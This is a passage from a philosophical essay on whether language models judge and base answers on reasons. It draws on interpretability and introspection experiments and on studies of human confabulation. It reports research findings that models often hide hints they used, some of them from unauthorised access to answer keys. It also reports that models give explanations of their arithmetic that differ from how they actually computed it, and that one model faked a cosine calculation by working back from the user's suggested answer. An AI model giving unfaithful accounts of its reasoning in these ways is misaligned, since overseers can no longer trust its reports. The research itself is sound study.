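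These ambiguities are real in a program that outputs only a number, but they matter less for a language model, which can produce "not", "if" and "must". Softmax gives the probability of a word, not of the claim it helps to make. A model might choose each word of "2 + 2 must be 4" with a probability of 90 per cent, and the sentence would still state a necessity. A firing nerve cell does not have one of Kant's forms either, so if lacking one were a reason to deny that a system judges, it would also be a reason to deny that people do. Seo makes only the weaker claim that similar functions do not make two things identical.

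### Simulated reasoning and lean beliefs

Ross said that a machine only simulates adding, as a flight simulator only simulates flying. Kempt and Lavie take the opposite view of reasoning, which they define as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that a system can have this ability purely in its behaviour. A reasoning model imitates a person who thinks aloud. It writes down a step, uses that step to produce the next, and may detect a mistake and try another way. Imitating reasoning in this way is like simulating addition. Unlike a simulated flood, which wets nobody, a correct simulation of adding 13 and 25 produces a real result, 38.

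Kempt and Lavie support this with comparisons to human thinking. Children learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults often use shortcuts that they could not justify. Kempt and Lavie admit that models' reasoning is brittle, since models lack common sense and direct contact with the world, and one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. They also mention an experiment in which models solved certain problems equally well when meaningless filler replaced the written steps, so the reasoning does not always take place in the written steps.

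If reasoning is whatever solves problems in this way, models clearly reason, as their contributions to new mathematical proofs confirm. Judging also requires taking something to be so. On Broome's account, Claude took the earlier steps of its proof to support the later ones only if the conclusions seemed right to it in a way that was open to correction. A model that checks its steps and replaces the faulty ones has at least part of the disposition this involves. But if seeming right is more than a disposition, a correct proof does not show that anything seemed right to Claude.

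Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question through beliefs, desires and intentions. They think that models have internal representations, but that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. Programming agents offer some evidence of such dispositions. An agent may divide a task into parts, write a plan, carry it out over many steps and change it when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent has beliefs about the code and a goal it is trying to achieve.

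The most serious complication is that a small change in the wording of a request can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to credit the model with a single set of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. Or one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the differences, in which case a model may not believe everything it produces. They also observe that an agent's goals come from its user's instructions. This is a weak objection, since an employee's goals at work often come from her manager, and she still has beliefs about how to achieve them. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

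Grzankowski and colleagues go a little further and think a model may have beliefs in a lean sense, which they call "F-belief" after Jerry Fodor. An F-belief is an internal state that has a content and plays the usual causal role of a belief with that content. Human beliefs may involve more, such as feelings and self-awareness, but an F-belief would still be a genuine mental state. Being caused doesn't stop a state from being an F-belief, since its causal role is part of what makes it a belief.

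However, they count rational deliberation among the more demanding abilities, which they are slower to ascribe to models. Judgement in the sense used here seems closer to deliberation than to F-belief. A model might have an F-belief that the pipes may freeze, if a state with that content led it to recommend turning on the heating. To judge that they may freeze, it would also have to hold this on grounds that it could be asked to give. It can easily print "because the thermometer reads 3 degrees", but this doesn't show that the reading was its ground, since the juror who disliked the defendant's face could just as easily cite the fingerprints.

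## Whether a model's stated reasons produce its answers

The juror had a good reason to convict, but it was not the reason for his vote. Philosophers use the word "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. If Davidson was right that the operative reason is a cause, an experiment could in principle show what a belief is based on. Nobody can run that experiment on the juror, because it would mean returning him to the moment before the vote and removing his knowledge of the fingerprints without changing anything else in his mind.

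Researchers can do almost exactly this with a language model. They can run the same weights on the same text repeatedly with the random choices fixed, then change one sentence of the text, or one number inside the layers, and compare the answers. If a model recommends turning on the heating "because the thermometer reads 3 degrees", they can alter the internal state that represents the reading and see whether the recommendation changes.

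Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a common version of this test, called activation patching. One prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the correct continuation is "C". A second prompt replaces the middle sentence with "All Q are C", so "C" no longer follows. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and stores its components' values. She then runs it on the second prompt, overwriting one component's value with the stored one. If this makes "C" much more probable, the component helps produce the conclusion.

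A conclusion can depend on premises in the wrong way, as Brewer's hypnotist case showed. Chan and colleagues mention a mechanism in models that have only learned to continue texts. It finds the names in a passage, makes any name that has occurred twice less likely to come next, and makes the remaining name more likely. Given "John and Mary went out, and John gave a bottle to", it correctly produces "Mary". It would also correctly produce "C" after "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", because A and B have each occurred twice. But it would do the same after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where "C" does not follow. To test whether a model bases its conclusion on the premises, an experimenter therefore has to vary whether the premises support the conclusion, and not only what the premises are.

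### Clues that the reasoning leaves out

The simplest experiments change only the question. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

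Young extended the experiment to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One presented it as a Stanford professor's belief, another as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and another as information from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, not counting a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference to this rate, but the kind of hint made more. The models acknowledged the hint from the answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor's belief in 53.9 per cent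 and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, gave 97.3 per cent for the hint citing a professor's opinion, while the stricter method gave 53.9. A model's reasoning can mention the professor's opinion without giving it as the reason for the answer, and only the stricter method is designed to distinguish the two. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient standard and possible changes to the model.

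A switch to the hinted answer also does not prove that the hint caused it. Any added sentence might make a model change an answer it was unsure of, and about a third of random switches would land on the hinted option. Young did not include a run with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint. In some of the apparent omissions, the hint may therefore have had no influence for the model to report.

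A reasoning model's working can also differ from its reply to the user. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the workings but only 28.6 per cent of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 switched answers in the same way. In 55.4 per cent of them the hint appears only in the working, in 32.4 per cent in both places, and in 11.8 per cent in neither. The gap need not involve concealment, since a short reply leaves out many things, but someone who reads only the reply often cannot tell what the answer is based on.

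If a model omits the hint, its stated reasons are incomplete, but they may still have affected its answer. The hint may have led the model to look for arguments for one option, and those arguments may have produced the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the written steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, one team found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on models' answers to mathematics questions. In another experiment, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the steps to words that people mumble to jog their memory.

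That comparison may fit some of the steps, but in the first result, a large share of them did affect the answer. Removing a step can also make no difference because another step contains the same information, as happens in many human proofs. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such findings, many of them from smaller public models, may not hold for the newest models.

### Replacing the middle step

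Altering the text cannot reveal a step that a model never writes down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a second network to approximate the model using "features", components that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They used this network to form hypotheses about which features influenced which others, then tested them by strengthening or weakening the features in the original model.

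In their simplest example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The second network pointed to the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

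This is strong evidence that an unwritten content served as a premise. The text still mentioned Dallas and asked for a capital. The researchers had changed only the middle step, and the model gave the answer that follows from the new one. In Brewer's example, the hypnotist had to supply the correct total, whereas here the researchers supplied only the state and the model found its capital.

However, Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The answer had two causes at once, so the reason "because Dallas is in Texas" would be true but incomplete. The same is presumably true of people when they work out something they also half remember.

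In a medical example, the reason the model gave matched the one that produced its answer. Researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances and then explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about a poor appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

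In one arithmetical example, the method a model described differed from the one it used. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway that estimated the sum at roughly 92 and another that worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign of this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training texts, and learned to add separately.

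The model's account is still a correct justification, like Wittgenstein's calculation for 13 × 25. It is false only as a description of how the model reached 95. The account is enough to show a teacher that the model can defend its answer, but it doesn't show what the answer was based on.

In a worse case from the same paper, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times this was 4. Internally, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the cosine it gave changed too. When the task involved the square root of 64, which the model could work out, it arrived at 8 whatever the user had suggested. The two written calculations look equally plausible, and only the interventions showed which one had produced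 its result.

The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish. Their results therefore show that inner steps sometimes work as premises, but not how often they do.

### Asking a model about its own states

If a model could report its inner states reliably, users could ask it what its answers rest on. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests whether models have any such ability. One requirement is "grounding": a model's description of a state must depend causally on that state, so that the description would change if the state were different. This is the test for basing, applied to a model's reports about itself.

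Lindsey recorded a model's inner activity as it processed a request to talk about some word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern for the concept of bread. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. To count as a success, the model had to report the injection before it produced the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model said that it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

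Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question about the juror. He inserted the word "bread" into the conversation, where it did not fit, as if the model had produced it. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, Claude accepted the word as intended. Whether Claude said it had meant the word therefore depended partly on its earlier inner states, not just on the text.

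Later studies confirm that some models can detect injections, but cast doubt on whether they can identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large public models. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one. Alibaba's Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections at the most favourable layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. When a model does name the right concept, it may do so only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Injections also led Qwen to make some false claims about itself. At one setting, it said 29 per cent of the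 time that it felt as though it had hands.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how another public model, Google's Gemma, detects injections. Some features respond to the injection and suppress others that would otherwise lead to the answer "no". Gemma could tell trials with injections from trials without them only after the later stages of training, but that training also held back its reports. When the researchers removed its learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it noticed an injection is therefore weak evidence that it did not notice one.

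Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they injected no concept and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these prompts as injections. When the models could also answer "manipulated text", Meta's Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers do not conclude that models cannot introspect, but they point out that a simple rule could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity inside the model became too large. Like a frost alarm, such a rule would respond reliably to a state without having any thought about it.

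Their criticism applies to claims about self-knowledge and does not affect the evidence about Dallas and Texas. A premise can guide a conclusion even if the thinker does not separately represent the premise as one of its own states. None of these experiments tests for apperception, because even a model that detected every injection would only be observing its own states.

### Mistaken explanations in people

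People also give false accounts of why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. In the best-known example, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, but they explained their choices by the quality of the material, and none of them mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases rely on general ideas about what might plausibly cause their choice, without looking inward at all. Claude's story about carrying the 1 seems to have a similar origin, and Lederman and Mahowald draw the same comparison for the guesses of "apple".

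Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and changed the result of the choice. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, a researcher showed a participant two photographs of women and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the researcher secretly handed over the other photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Many participants failed to notice and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. In a later experiment with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the switches, and at most half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

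*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is meant to be about. The argument has some merit, since a shopper may know that the last pair seemed softest to her without knowing that its position made it seem so. Her stated reason would then be her real reason, even though the pair's position caused it, much as a hint can prompt arguments that really do persuade a model. This defence does not help with the switched photographs, because a feature that only the rejected face has cannot be why someone preferred the other face.

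So if misreporting their own reasons shows that models do not judge, it shows the same about people, at least in such cases. A more careful critic could say that people are usually right about their grounds and models usually are not. The experiments do not settle this, since researchers designed most of them to produce errors in both people and models. It would be more informative to ask models and people the same everyday questions and compare how often they drop a conclusion when they lose the ground they gave for it.

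### What a causal role leaves open

For a functionalist, the Texas experiment comes close to showing that a model judged on certain grounds. A state with one content combined with another content and produced what the two together support. If a model's inner states regularly behaved like this, and the model withdrew its conclusions when it lost the grounds for them, a functionalist would have good reason to say that it judged on those grounds. Boghossian's taking condition also requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. Researchers could look for a state that meets this condition, but they would first need to agree on what such a state would be.

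Someone who holds that no causal role amounts to judging can accept all of these results. On that view, the model produced "Sacramento" because researchers had activated certain features, as expected of a causal system. Even tracing every step in the model would not change this person's mind, because it could only uncover more causes, and the disagreement is about what judgement is.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) illustrates how hard it is to settle the question by measurement. Højer holds that a model's apparent reasoning reflects regularities in its training data. He proposes to measure whether the model's next-token probabilities stay the same when a problem is reworded without changing its logic, and how reliably the model applies rules such as modus ponens. But he adds that the results would only illustrate how stable the model is. He also cites models' logical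 lapses in support of his view, though it is hard to see why lapses should count against reasoning if perfect consistency would not count in its favour.

The experiments have more force against particular claims about what an answer was based on. If a ground made no difference to an answer, the answer was not based on it. Anyone who thinks basing involves causes has to accept this, whatever they think about machines. For example, whether or not Claude judged anything, it did not get 4 by working out the cosine of 23,423.
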